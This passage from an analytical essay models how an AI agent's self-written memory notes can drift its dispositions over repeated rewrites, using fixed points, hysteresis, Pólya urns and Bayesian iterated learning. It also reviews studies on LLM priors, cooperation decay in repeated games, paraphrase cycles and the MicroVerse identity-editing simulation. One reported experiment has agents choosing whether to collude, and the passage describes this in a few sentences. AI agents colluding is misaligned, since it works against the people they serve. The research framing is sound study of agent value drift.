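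If G is below 1, the only fixed point is 0, and notes settle there from any starting value. If G is above 1, 0, the neutral value, is unstable and there are two stable end states. At G = 1.5 these are about +0.86 and −0.86. Notes that start at +0.02 reach 0.10 after four rewrites, 0.45 after eight and 0.83 after twelve. Notes that start at −0.02 reach the same values with the opposite sign. Two copies of the agent with almost identical first notes therefore end up with one asking about nearly everything and the other about nearly nothing.

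Random noise in the early rewrites mostly determines which of the two ends the loop reaches. While x is small, each rewrite multiplies the noise from earlier ones by 1.5, so the earliest noise has the largest effect. If each rewrite adds noise of the same size, the first accounts for 56% of the variance in the lean that eventually carries the loop to one side, and the first three account for 91%. With a gain of 1.5, the character of a long-lived assistant could depend largely on what happened in its first few sessions.

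Once the loop has settled at one end, each rewrite removes roughly three-fifths of any small disturbance, because the map's slope at 0.86 is about 0.39. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 per rewrite, the state fluctuates by about 0.11 and would cross to the other side extremely rarely. With noise of 0.4, it would cross from time to time. Strictly speaking, a noisy loop of this type has one long-run distribution with two humps, and "two end states" is shorthand that holds for periods much shorter than the typical wait for a crossing.

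### Tipping points and hysteresis

A small writing bias keeps both end states but moves the boundary between their basins. With x' = tanh(1.5x + c) and c = 0.1, the boundary moves from 0 to about −0.21, so neutral notes now lead to the cautious end state unless random variation changes the outcome. An assistant already at the bold end state stays there.

The constant c can also stand for a steady outside push, such as a new instruction to be more careful. Suppose the assistant has settled at the bold end, and its developer slowly strengthens the push toward caution and then weakens it again.

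| Push toward caution (c) | Settled state while the push rises | Settled state while the push falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.86 | +0.86 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | +0.89 |
| 0.2 | −0.65 | +0.92 |
| 0.21 | +0.92 | +0.92 |

A push of up to about 0.208 makes the assistant a little less bold. Beyond this tipping point, the bold end state no longer exists and the loop moves to the cautious one. Removing the push does not reverse the change, because the cautious state exists without it. To restore the original behaviour, the developer would have to push about as hard in the opposite direction. This dependence on the path taken is called hysteresis. At a push of 0.21, just past the threshold, the loop takes about 70 rewrites to cross over and spends most of them near its old position, so a developer who stops watching after 20 would conclude that the new instruction had done very little.

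Tallam uses "hysteresis" for the shift in behaviour that remained after an agent's original self-description was restored, and calls the fraction that remained, 68%, the hysteresis ratio. The decisiveness rating was 7.0 with the edited description alone and still 7.0 after the agent had accumulated memories, so the memories had no visible effect until the original description was restored.

The ratio does not show that there were two end states. A loop with only one fixed point also keeps much of a deviation for a while, and in the running example 68% would remain 19 rewrites after the push ended. None of the experiment's four conditions tracks the restored agent through further rewrites. Telling a slow return from a permanent change requires running the loop for several half-lives after the push ends.

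The phrase "tipping point" also needs care. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents easy maths problems, which they could solve more efficiently without a software tool, and then tested them on hard problems where the tool helped. The agents kept a history of their choices and rewards in the prompt. One model, trained further to encourage tool use, used the tool on 57.3% of the hard problems at the start and on 17.2% after five rounds. Each round's rate was between 72% and 83% of the one before, which is what a loop settling toward a low fixed point would produce. A tipping point would show up as slow change that speeds up after a threshold, or as runs that start on either side of a threshold and move apart. The number of easy problems also rose from round to round, so the map was not the same each time.

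Their experiment on collusion comes closer. Eight agents chose whether to collude, with a shared record of earlier choices and outcomes, and colluding paid off only if enough of them joined in. Collusion grew over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. This threshold plays the same role as the unstable fixed point at zero in the saturating model. However, the researchers changed the rules to move the threshold, whereas a direct test of two basins would hold the rules fixed and vary the starting history. The rewards also came from outside the loop, and the agents influenced one another, so the result is only an analogy for one assistant reading its own notes.

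### What holds if the map is not a straight line

A more general model replaces G·x + c with any curve h(x) that gives the average lean of a new note when the existing notes lean x. The contraction-mapping theorem, which Stefan Banach published in 1922, covers this case. If a map multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some fixed k below 1, it has exactly one fixed point. Every starting state converges to that point, and its distance from the point is multiplied by at most k at each step. The memory loop meets this condition if the slope of h stays between −1 and some maximum gain below 1 at every possible lean, not only near neutral.

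The formulas for the straight line then become bounds. The fixed point is at most |h(0)|/(1 − G) from neutral, where G is now the maximum gain. If the assistant's notes lean at most 0.05 after it reads neutral ones, and the gain never exceeds 0.9, the loop will settle within 0.5 of neutral, with a half-life of at most about 34 rewrites when r = 0.2. The bias amplification formula still gives the worst case, but the exact fixed point and the formula for the spread no longer hold.

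The theorem as stated has no noise. *A survey of average contractive iterated function systems* (Stenflo, 2012) covers the noisy case by treating each step as a function drawn at random. Both copies go through the same random function, so they have the same session and the same luck. If a step on average multiplies the distance between them by a factor below 1, whatever their starting states, and the average step from at least one state is finite, then the loop has a single long-run distribution, which it approaches at an exponential rate from every start. Individual rewrites may therefore enlarge differences. For example, if an assistant replaces its whole memory each time, doubling its lean in one rewrite out of ten and keeping 80% of it in the other nine, the average factor is 0.92 and the effect of its starting lean still fades.

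Convergence does not require even the average condition. *Locally Contractive Iterated Function Systems* (Steinsaltz, 1999) shows that the random functions can converge when contraction in one region compensates for expansion elsewhere. A measured gain above 1 near neutral is therefore a warning sign, not proof that the notes will end up in different places.

At the boundary, where the gain is 1 and differences neither shrink nor grow, the outcome depends on details that the gain does not capture. An ordinary random walk has no long-run distribution. *An Iterated Random Function with Lipschitz Number One* (Abrams, Landau and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2003) studies a process that at each step draws a random number and replaces the state with its distance from that number. This step never moves two states further apart, and it often just shifts both by the same amount. The process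 still settles into one long-run distribution if the random numbers are bounded and are not all multiples of a single number, because the step occasionally folds a range of states onto itself. The ends of the caution scale could have a similar effect on an assistant with a gain of 1. In the running example, the drift would bring the average copy to the cautious end after about 530 rewrites, and the copy would then stay near that end.

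All these results require the condition to hold between distant states as well as neighbouring ones. On a continuous line, if it holds for neighbouring states it also holds for distant ones, because a path of small steps connects any two states and shrinking each step shrinks the whole distance. Stenflo gives an example where this fails. The possible states are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and the map sends everything in the lower group to 0 and everything in the upper group to 3. Any small disturbance disappears in one step, yet there are two end states. An assistant's notes would behave similarly if every version contained either "ask first" or "use your judgement", with nothing in between. An experimenter who changed the notes slightly would see them return to the same end state every time, and would find the other only by starting some copies from very different notes.

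## How much memory the agent keeps

The map replaces a fixed fraction r of the memory at each rewrite. If the memory consists of separate notes, r depends on how many notes it holds. The two extreme designs are a window, which keeps only the last K notes, and an endless log, which keeps every note. If the email assistant writes one note per session and gives equal weight to every note it reads, the state x is the average lean of those notes, and a new note's lean is G·x + c + noise, as before.

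### A window wanders more slowly as it grows

Suppose the gain is 1, there is no writing bias, and the window holds two neutral notes. Chance then makes the next note lean +1. With no further noise, each later note is the average of the two before it, so the leans run 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.69 and approach 2/3. The accidental note leaves the window after two sessions, but two-thirds of its lean is permanent.

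For a window of K notes, the permanent share is 2/(K + 1). This follows from a weighted sum of the notes' leans, in which the newest note has weight K, the next K − 1, and so on down to 1 for the oldest. When a new note arrives, every older note loses one unit of weight, so the sum falls by K·x, where x is the average lean of the K notes. Without noise, the new note has lean x and weight K, so it adds K·x back and the sum doesn't change. If chance adds e to the new note's lean, the sum rises by K·e. The weights add up to K(K + 1)/2, so the weighted average rises by 2e/(K + 1), and no later step undoes the change.

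The window therefore follows a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 2s/(K + 1). With K = 9 the permanent share is 0.2, which matches the rewrite share in the running example. With K = 99 the steps are a tenth as large, so the notes need a hundred times as many sessions to wander as far, but they keep wandering for any finite K.

When the gain G is below 1, the window's capacity K changes how quickly deviations fade. At G = 0.9, a deviation halves in about 33 notes for K = 9 and about 330 for K = 99. Both windows settle around c/(1 − G) = 0.5, provided that G and c don't depend on K.

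### An endless log freezes

When the log already holds n notes, a new one makes up only 1/(n + 1) of the total:

x(n+1) = x(n) + [c − (1 − G)·x(n) + noise]/(n + 1).

The rewrite share now shrinks with every session. At G = 1 with no writing bias, only the noise term remains, and the noise in note k moves the average by 1/k of its size. The squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 1.64, so the total variance is finite and the state converges. If the log starts empty, the first note accounts for 61% of the variance in the final value and the first ten for 94%, so chance in the earliest sessions largely determines the assistant's final lean.

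The table compares the typical distance from neutral at G = 1, with s = 0.5 and no writing bias. All three memories start with neutral notes, and the log starts with nine of them.

| Notes written | Window of 9 | Window of 99 | Endless log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

The value of 10 is past the end of the caution scale, where the linear model no longer applies. Over the first hundred notes, the log changes more than the long window because the log is still short and each new note makes up a large part of it.

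Deviations in the log shrink just as slowly. At a gain G below 1, the fraction of a deviation that survives while the log grows from m to n notes is about (m/n)^(1 − G). At G = 0.9, a deviation present at the 10th note is still about 63% of its original size at the 1,000th. It halves only when the log has grown about a thousandfold, to some 10,000 notes. A log that starts neutral is only about halfway to its fixed point of 0.5 after 1,000 notes. An experimenter who sees no change over several hundred sessions could easily conclude, wrongly, that the assistant has reached its final state.

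The same sluggishness also slows a runaway. At G = 1.05, a lean doubles only when the log grows about a millionfold. At G = 1, the effect of a writing bias keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of notes, so a bias of 0.05 would need roughly 270 million notes to move the average by one unit. An endless log therefore protects well against late drift but hardly at all against a bad start.

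Few real agents keep an endless log in view. A log that the software cuts to a size limit, as OpenClaw does with its long-term memory file, becomes a window once it is full. The state changes more slowly as the log fills, then resumes its walk at the window's pace. A model may also give recent notes more weight than old ones, which would have a similar effect. Summarizing notes raises a separate problem, because the summary can lose or distort what they recorded.

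### The Pólya urn

One version of the endless log has an exact solution. Suppose each note is either for asking first or against it, and the log starts with three notes for and one against. In each session the assistant picks a note at random, follows it, and adds another of the same kind. This process is a Pólya urn, named for the version in which someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour.

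The probability that the next note is "for" equals the current share of "for" notes, so the expected share never changes. This is a gain of 1 with no writing bias. Each log still converges to its own share, and these final shares follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.19. One copy in eight ends with a majority against asking, although every copy started with the same four notes, three for and one against. If the log had started with 30 notes for and 10 against, the standard deviation would be 0.07.

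The order of the notes doesn't affect their probability. The sequence for, for, against has probability 3/4 × 4/5 × 1/6 = 0.1, and for, against, for has 3/4 × 1/5 × 4/6 = 0.1. The notes therefore look exactly like tosses of a biased coin whose bias someone chose at random before the first toss. Someone reading a finished log cannot tell whether the assistant always had a fixed tendency to ask in 60% of cases or acquired it by chance. Restarting many copies from the same four notes would show which is true, because copies with a fixed tendency would end up alike.

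### Readers that start from a prior

The urn has no base disposition to return to, but a theory from language research includes one. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses iterated learning, the chain of language learners described earlier, for learners who all have the same prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible languages before hearing anything. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the previous learner's sentences, which gives a posterior, the probabilities after hearing them.

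If each learner samples a language at random according to its posterior, the chain converges to the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke and however many sentences each generation hears. This happens because the prior acts at every generation, while the starting language enters only once. The main condition is that the chain can get from any language to any other. If two languages share nothing and speakers never make errors, each language lasts forever.

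A frozen model that reads its notes in a new session resembles such a learner, with the base disposition as the prior. It fits the theory better than a person would in one respect, because it carries over only its notes from earlier sessions. Chazelle and Wang (2016) remark in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that these experiments fail when one person plays every learner in turn, because the person remembers earlier rounds.

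The agent's notes keep changing even after the chain converges to the prior. Over a long run, the fraction of time the chain spends in each state matches that state's prior probability. An assistant with a broad prior would wander over the prior's whole range indefinitely.

The outcome changes if learners pick the most probable language instead of sampling. Griffiths and Kalish worked through a case with two languages that agree on some objects and disagree on others. Suppose the languages agree on half the objects, speakers err 5% of the time, each learner hears one utterance, and the prior gives the first language 60%. Learners who sample end up speaking the first language 60% of the time, and the gap between its current frequency and 60% shrinks by about three-fifths per generation. Learners who pick the most probable language end up speaking the first language about 95% of the time, because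 they choose it every time the utterance fits both languages. Any prior for the first language between 50% and 95% gives the same result, so the final frequencies barely reflect the strength of the prior.

Picking can also understate a prior. If the languages agreed on only a tenth of the objects, the first would end at about 76%, below its prior of 90%. For a memory loop, though, exaggeration is probably the usual danger. An assistant that ends each session by recording the single most likely account of its user ("prefers to be asked") is closer to picking than to sampling.

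### Capacity, speed and destination

Suppose now that the assistant's memory holds n notes, each for or against asking, and that it replaces all of them at once. It infers a tendency p from the notes, then writes n new ones, each "for" with probability p. Let its prior count as much as four notes. If the prior mean is m and k of the n notes are for asking, the expected share of new notes for asking is

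(4m + k)/(4 + n).

A deviation of the notes from m therefore shrinks by a factor of n/(n + 4) in each generation, which is the retention.

| Notes in memory | Retention | Half-life in generations | Half-life in notes written | Shift from a writing bias of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 3.1 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 96 | 0.96 | 17 | 1,630 | 0.25 |

The long-run distribution of p is the prior in all three rows, so capacity changes how quickly p approaches that distribution but not the distribution itself. This is consistent with the earlier result that a higher gain multiplies the writing bias, because here the prior plays the part of c. In the notation of the map, G = n/(n + 4) and c = (1 − G)·m. More notes raise G, but c falls in proportion to 1 − G, so c/(1 − G) remains m.

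The last column adds a bias in the writing itself. It assumes that the assistant's phrasing raises the expected share of notes for asking by 0.01 in every generation, however many notes the assistant reads. The resulting shift is 0.01·(n + 4)/4, which is 0.02 with four notes and 0.25 with 96. Whether a bigger memory is safe therefore depends on where the bias comes from, because more notes dilute a bias in the reader's prior but let a bias in its writing accumulate.

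Experiments with people support the general picture. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes experiments in which chains of people passed on the relation between two quantities. The chains converged within one to four generations to a rising straight line, whatever relation they started from. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, found that even a weak bias towards regularity can produce regular languages over repeated transmission. *Neutral evolution* (2011) links the kind of learner they studied to neutral drift, the biologists' term for change through chance copying that favours no variant. It argues that this link strengthens the case for drift as the null model of language change. Drift is also a suitable null model for changes in an agent's notes.

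The chain forgets its starting point only if capacity stays fixed. Chazelle and Wang proved that the original language can survive forever if the number of sentences each generation hears grows like the logarithm of the generation number. Suppose the assistant has one of two characters, with equal prior probabilities. One writes notes in favor of asking 70% of the time, and the other does so 30% of the time. Their formula guarantees a 95% chance that any later generation still has the original character if the first generation reads 110 notes and the thousandth reads 282. These numbers are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. An endless log grows much faster than that, but it keeps old notes, whereas each generation in their model writes new ones.

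### Counting its own notes as evidence

A Bayesian assistant that keeps all its notes behaves differently from one that replaces them. Suppose the log starts empty and the prior counts as three notes for asking and one against. In each session, the assistant samples a tendency from its posterior and writes one note accordingly. If k of the n notes so far favor asking, the next one does too with probability (3 + k)/(4 + n). This is the Pólya urn described earlier, with the prior in place of the four starting notes.

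Across many copies, the final shares still follow the prior, but each copy settles permanently at its own value. The assistant mistakenly treats each note as new evidence about what the user wants, even though it wrote the note from its own beliefs. After 100 notes, the standard deviation of its belief has shrunk from 0.19 to about 0.04, although it has learned nothing about the user. Adding four notes in favor of asking at the start permanently raises the average final share from 0.75 to 0.875, whereas a memory that replaced four notes at a time would lose half of this effect in one generation.

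Restating a real event causes a similar error. Suppose one complaint from the user doubles the odds that the user wants to be asked. The assistant records the complaint and repeats it in its next five notes. If the assistant starts from even odds and counts all six notes as separate complaints, it arrives at odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, when the evidence supports 2 to 1, or 67%.

Double counting can also push the gain above 1. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, modelled learners who hear sentences from several speakers but must choose one language, as if all the sentences came from one speaker. With 5% errors, each extra sentence in one language multiplies its odds by 19, so two sentences against one make the majority language 19 times as likely, before the prior. The population then no longer converges to the prior. One language takes over almost completely,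 and the starting shares help determine which.

With three sentences per learner and a prior of 0.6 for the first language, the threshold is a starting share of about 0.4465. The slope of Smith's map at that point is about 1.27, so a small difference from the threshold grows by roughly a quarter each generation. A larger sample exaggerates the prior's preference more. When both languages start out equally common, the first one ends at a share of 0.60 with one sentence per learner, 0.82 with two and 0.98 with three. Smith notes that when learners hear only one speaker and pick the most probable language, a smaller sample exaggerates the preference more.

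Applying this to an agent's notes takes an extra inference, because Smith's populations are infinite and contain no chance variation. But a log from many sessions is also a mixed sample, and an assistant that records a single answer to "what kind of assistant am I?" is making Smith's forced choice. An assistant that records a proportion, such as "asked first in 14 of 20 sessions", avoids it. Smith suggests that learners who allow for several sources may recover the original result. An agent could do the equivalent by labeling each note as new or as a repeat of an older one. How far language models discount repeated notes without such labels is an empirical question.

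### Language models as iterated learners

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used GPT-4 in place of the learners. In one task, they told the model how many of ten coin tosses came up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. They then simulated ten tosses of a coin with the predicted share of heads as its bias, and put the result in a new prompt. Other tasks involved lifespans, cake baking times and the strength of causes. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, and the chains appeared to reach a stable distribution after 1 to 11 steps. The results broadly resembled those from people, though Zhu and Griffiths compared the two mostly by eye.

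Their interpretation assumes that the model samples from a posterior, and the coin task gives a reason to doubt this. The predictions clustered near 0 and 100 heads, as if GPT-4 had a prior that most coins are almost completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered another explanation. Suppose a model just repeats the observed share, so that 7 heads in 10 gives a prediction of 70 in 100. The simulated tosses still vary by chance, so the chain drifts until it reaches 0 or 10 heads and then stays there. The probability of ending at 10 equals the starting share of heads, and a prior does not affect the result.

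This is a random walk with a gain of 1 on a bounded scale, and the number of tosses is its capacity. If p is the current share, each step with N tosses multiplies the average of p(1 − p) by 1 − 1/N. That average reaches zero once every chain has reached a share of 0 or 1. With ten tosses it falls 10% per step, or about 72% over a 12-step chain, and its half-life is about 7 steps. With 100 tosses, the half-life would be about 69 steps.

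Cui and Yu proposed testing whether the final distribution changes when the starting value is varied. On the coin task, GPT-4o-mini's final distribution depended on the start, which is consistent with simple copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended in the same place from every start. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting no heads, and the small Gemma 2 model showed the reverse pattern. On the lifespan task, every model gave consistent results from every start.

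For a memory loop, this is better read as a test of the gain than as a test of whether a model decides by sampling or deterministically, which is how Cui and Yu present it. A deterministic model that always reported the average of its posterior would also forget its starting point, because the prior would pull it back at each step. Cui and Yu accept that some deterministic processes could pass. GPT-4o-mini showed no pull towards any particular answer on the coin task, but it did on lifespans, where its training presumably gave it firm expectations. An agent's gain may therefore vary from one value to another, with firm dispositions returning to their baseline while vague ones wander.

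Both studies are limited as evidence about notes. The 2024 models answered with single numbers, the experimenters' software generated the data for each next step, and the questions were about facts. A model that writes its own account of a session can add emphasis or a general rule, which these chains did not allow.

### Longer histories in repeated games

The best recent evidence on memory length concerns behaviour closer to values, though the agents did not write their own notes. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four social dilemmas, games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. They tested seven open models, let each interaction run for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. The history listed every player's moves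 word for word.

A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game, and the other ten stayed at or near full cooperation. When the history grew from 2 rounds to 80, cooperation fell by between 3 percentage points (Mistral-7B in the Trust Game) and 85 (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). A short history could still produce more cooperation than none. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 1.4% of Trust Game rounds with no history, 51.2% with two rounds of history and 9.5% with 80.

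The content of the history mattered more than its length. In the Trust Game, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. It recovered less when they kept more of the real rounds. A long window probably harms cooperation because a defection remains visible for 80 rounds instead of two, and each response to it adds another defection to the record. This agrees with the window model, in which a deviation fades more slowly when capacity is larger.

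Their results on variation between runs are less clear. They report that it rises sharply with longer histories and that agents get stuck in patterns set by early chance events, which is what a nearly frozen log would produce. The standard deviation did rise from 0.2 to 24.0 points for Llama-4-Scout in the Public Goods Game. Across the 18 declining pairings, though, it rose in ten and fell in eight, partly because many rates had dropped close to zero and had little room to vary. With a history of 40 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% in the Traveler's Dilemma with a standard deviation of 46.6, which suggests that the agents cooperated almost throughout in one of the three runs and hardly at all in the other two. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

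The effect of a given history also depended on how the models used it. With a history of 80, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of Trust Game rounds when it reasoned in writing before each move, and in every round when it did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning often lists past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. After they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game, its cooperation in that game at a history of 80 rose from 50.3% to 99.9%, with large gains in the other three games. Since 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, the training may have taught cooperation as well as a style of reasoning.

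These agents also reacted to one another, so part of each agent's history came from other agents. When Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80, the long-memory agent cooperated less than its partner, by 28 points for Llama-4-Scout in the Trust Game. A single assistant that reads its own notes has no partner to retaliate against. The closest equivalent is a log full of its own past mistakes or refusals. Testing whether a longer log of that kind changes the assistant's choices would require notes that it wrote itself.

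## How the agent rewrites its notes, and how often

Besides the size of an agent's memory, a developer chooses the instruction for each rewrite, such as "tidy these notes" or "record what you learned", and how often rewrites happen. In the map, the instruction mainly affects the gain G and the writing bias c. The interval between rewrites mainly affects how fast the loop moves and how noisy it is.

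### Paraphrase and the two-step cycle

The mildest rewriting instruction is to paraphrase. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* tested this for 15 rounds on human-written text, using 1,000 sentences and 300 paragraphs in English and 400 sentences in Chinese. Eight models paraphrased the English text. In each round, a model produced ten paraphrases of the current text, and the most probable one became the next input.

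The researchers compared versions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled for length. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama3-70B 0.60. A high score doesn't prove a cycle, because a text that had stopped changing would also score high. The distances between all pairs of rounds are better evidence, since even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did odd-numbered ones, and the two groups differed. For example, one sentence about the American filibuster alternated between "serves as a safeguard to prevent" and "acts as a protection to stop".

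The proposed explanation is that paraphrase is reversible. A paraphrase of a paraphrase can be the original, and a model with strong wording preferences tends to return to it. On paragraphs, paraphrase scored 0.80, and other reversible tasks scored similarly, with 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying and 0.87 for translating back and forth. Making informal text formal scored lower, at 0.65. The cycle persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they rotated between four models.

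Instructions to polish or clarify a text are similar to a memory-tidying prompt, so the same flips could occur in an agent's notes. But the experiment replaced the whole text each time. With a rewrite share of 0.2, the unchanged notes would damp the flips, as they do with over-correction.

The experiment doesn't show whether the agent's values change, since both phases of a cycle may mean the same thing and give the same probe score. If the scores do differ, because one phase has "should ask" and the other "may want to ask", an experimenter who probes after every tenth rewrite will always measure the same phase, and the agent will look steady. Probing after every ninth or eleventh rewrite measures both phases.

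### Staying close is different from settling

Tacheny ran his paraphrase loop and his negation loop on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. For the paraphrase loop, he told the model to make a sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly. For the negation loop, he told it to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate the main idea. He ran each loop once, and both started from the same sentence.

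Each paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95 for similarity to the version before it, where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75. Under the negation prompt, successive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6 for similarity to each other, and below 0.2 for similarity to the starting sentence.

The paraphrase loop levelled off some way from where it began. The first sentence had 11 words and said that music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations. The last had 27 words, described "a profound, shared emotional experience", and replaced "generations" with "time zones". The original doesn't mention emotion, and the prompt forbade any change of meaning, so these changes illustrate a writing bias. The bias has little effect on the similarity score, which at 0.75 is still above the 0.65 cut-off that Tacheny uses for texts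 that people would judge similar.

Tacheny calls this loop contractive because successive versions stay close together. In the map, contraction means that different starting points move closer together, which one starting sentence can't test. The telephone-game regressions described later address this more directly. If the model preserved meaning, "always ask first" and "never ask first" would stay far apart through all 50 rounds. A faithful paraphrase therefore has a gain of 1 for a value, and any bias in the rewording accumulates, so the value can drift even when a text similarity measure shows a stable loop.

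Even a tiny bias of this kind can matter when it applies to the whole memory. Suppose that after each ordinary rewrite the email assistant also polishes all its notes, and that the polishing adds 0.01 to the lean, or 0.03 of a dilemma. With the values of the running example, the expected state becomes

x' = 0.98x + 0.01 + 0.01,

and the fixed point moves from 0.5 to 1.0. Polishing everything doubles the settled lean because the ordinary rewrites remove only 2% of any deviation at a time.

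The negation loop is less relevant here, because no developer would tell an agent to negate its notes. A milder prompt, such as "challenge your earlier conclusions", might lower the gain, but nobody has shown this for values.

### More rewrites, same resting point

Suppose one copy of the email assistant rewrites a fifth of its memory every night and another does so every week. Time in the formulas is measured in rewrites, so both copies approach the same fixed point of 0.5 with a half-life of 34 rewrites, which takes 34 nights for the first copy and about eight months for the second. If both start from neutral notes, after four weeks the nightly copy has an expected lean of 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.41, and the weekly copy has an expected lean of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.19. More frequent rewriting therefore makes the expected lean approach the fixed point sooner and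 the noise build up sooner. In the long run, both schedules have the same standard deviation, about 0.5.

The long-run spread changes when each rewrite replaces more of the memory. With G = 0.9, c = 0.05 and s = 0.5 as before, the general formula for spread gives:

| Rewrite share r | Fixed point | Half-life in rewrites | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 138 | 0.25 |
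| 0.2 | 0.5 | 34 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.15 |

At r = 0.2, the memory mixes text from many rewrites, so their random variations partly cancel, whereas at r = 1 it holds only the latest batch and keeps all of that batch's variation. At any moment, about one copy in three would be less cautious than the base disposition at r = 1, compared with one in six at r = 0.2.

A loop that replaces everything settles about five times as fast, so experimental runs can be shorter. But estimating the average lean with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 132 copies instead of 25.

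A developer might instead rewrite less often and replace more each time. Five rewrites that each replace a fifth of the note leave 33% of the original text, so a single rewrite that replaces 67% has the same turnover. If the noise comes mostly from the writing and is the same for each rewrite, the spread rises from 0.50 to 0.93. If it comes mostly from the sessions themselves, a note that covers five sessions averages some of it out, and the spread could fall to about 0.42.

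### When a longer gap moves the resting point

The fixed point stays the same only if G and c do. A longer gap between rewrites can change both, because a rewrite that covers a week may draw on more evidence from outside the loop than one that covers a day. The feedback weight, f, is the share of a new note that this outside evidence determines.

Suppose the user replies to the assistant once a day and the replies, on average, support the base disposition. A new note then leans (1 − f)(G·x + c), and the fixed point becomes

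x* = (1 − f)c / [1 − (1 − f)G].

Suppose also that when the assistant rewrites its notes, its existing view counts as much as nine replies. A nightly rewrite uses one reply, so f = 1/10. A weekly rewrite uses seven, so f = 7/16, or about 0.44.

| Schedule | Feedback weight f | Fixed point | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly, no outside evidence | 0 | 0.50 | 34 days |
| Nightly, one reply | 0.10 | 0.24 | 18 days |
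| Weekly, no outside evidence | 0 | 0.50 | 34 weeks |
| Weekly, seven replies | 0.44 | 0.06 | 47 days |

The weekly schedule with replies takes longer to settle than the nightly one, but ends with a quarter of the lean. The smaller lean depends on the assistant having the replies themselves when it rewrites its notes. If the software has shortened the week's transcript, or the assistant works from its own daily summaries of what the user wrote, f may not rise at all. Unsupervised work also adds nothing from outside, however long the gap between rewrites.

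### MicroVerse: agents that edit their own identity

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, varied how readily agents revise a description of their own values. Their simulation puts 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, on a grid where water is scarce and an agent that runs out dies. Each agent has a profile that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Seven of the characters are ruthless, four are deeply helpful, and the rest fall between. At every turn, the prompt includes a permanent copy of the profile and a second copy that starts out identical but that the agent may edit.

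Each agent writes its own memories and scores them for importance from 1 to 10. When the total score of new memories reaches a threshold, the software sends a reflection prompt containing both profiles, the most important memories, and a note that most reflections change nothing. The agent then decides whether to revise the editable profile. The software also saves the profile every five turns, whether or not it has changed, so the timing of the measurements does not depend on the agent.

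Ng and colleagues ran one 40-turn simulation at each of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Agents alive at the end | Identities changed | Average turn of first change | Net new boundaries protecting others, ruthless group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 5 | 18.6 | +2 |
| 80 | 17 | 2 | 27.0 | +2 |
| 150 | 10 | 1 | 35.0 | 0 |

Lower thresholds produced more and earlier changes, as expected from the mechanism. At a threshold of 150, an agent would need to average nearly four points of importance per turn to reflect even once in 40 turns, so the zero in the last row is mostly due to agents having little opportunity to change.

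The few prosocial changes, in which ruthless characters added rules that protect others, went in the same direction at thresholds of 40 and 80, but two thresholds would agree half the time if the direction were random. Ng and colleagues call the evidence on direction limited. It comes from one model, one random seed per threshold and eight revisions among 75 agent histories.

The more serious limit for a memory loop is that the eight revisions come from eight different histories, with no agent in the sweep revising its profile twice. The data therefore cannot show whether one edit influences the next, and cannot be used to estimate the gain.

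A separate pilot with a threshold of 60 ran for up to 300 turns and came closer. In one of its nine runs, a water trader called Hale revised its identity five times and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception". In six of the other runs, Hale died before it could reflect. Deaths also complicate the comparison of thresholds, because the number of survivors went from 12 to 17 to 10 with no clear pattern.

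The pilot's results also depend heavily on the scoring. In one run with the lowest water cost, the ruthless group gained nine moral boundaries on a simple count. After the researchers merged close rewordings and sorted the rest with a keyword classifier, the net gain in boundaries that protect others was one. The character Mire began with no boundaries and added five, but the classifier labeled four of them as self-directed or not moral. The simple count clearly overstates prosocial change, but the classified figure may understate it, because the classifier labels any line without a matching keyword as self-directed. The classifier also includes one person's manual corrections.

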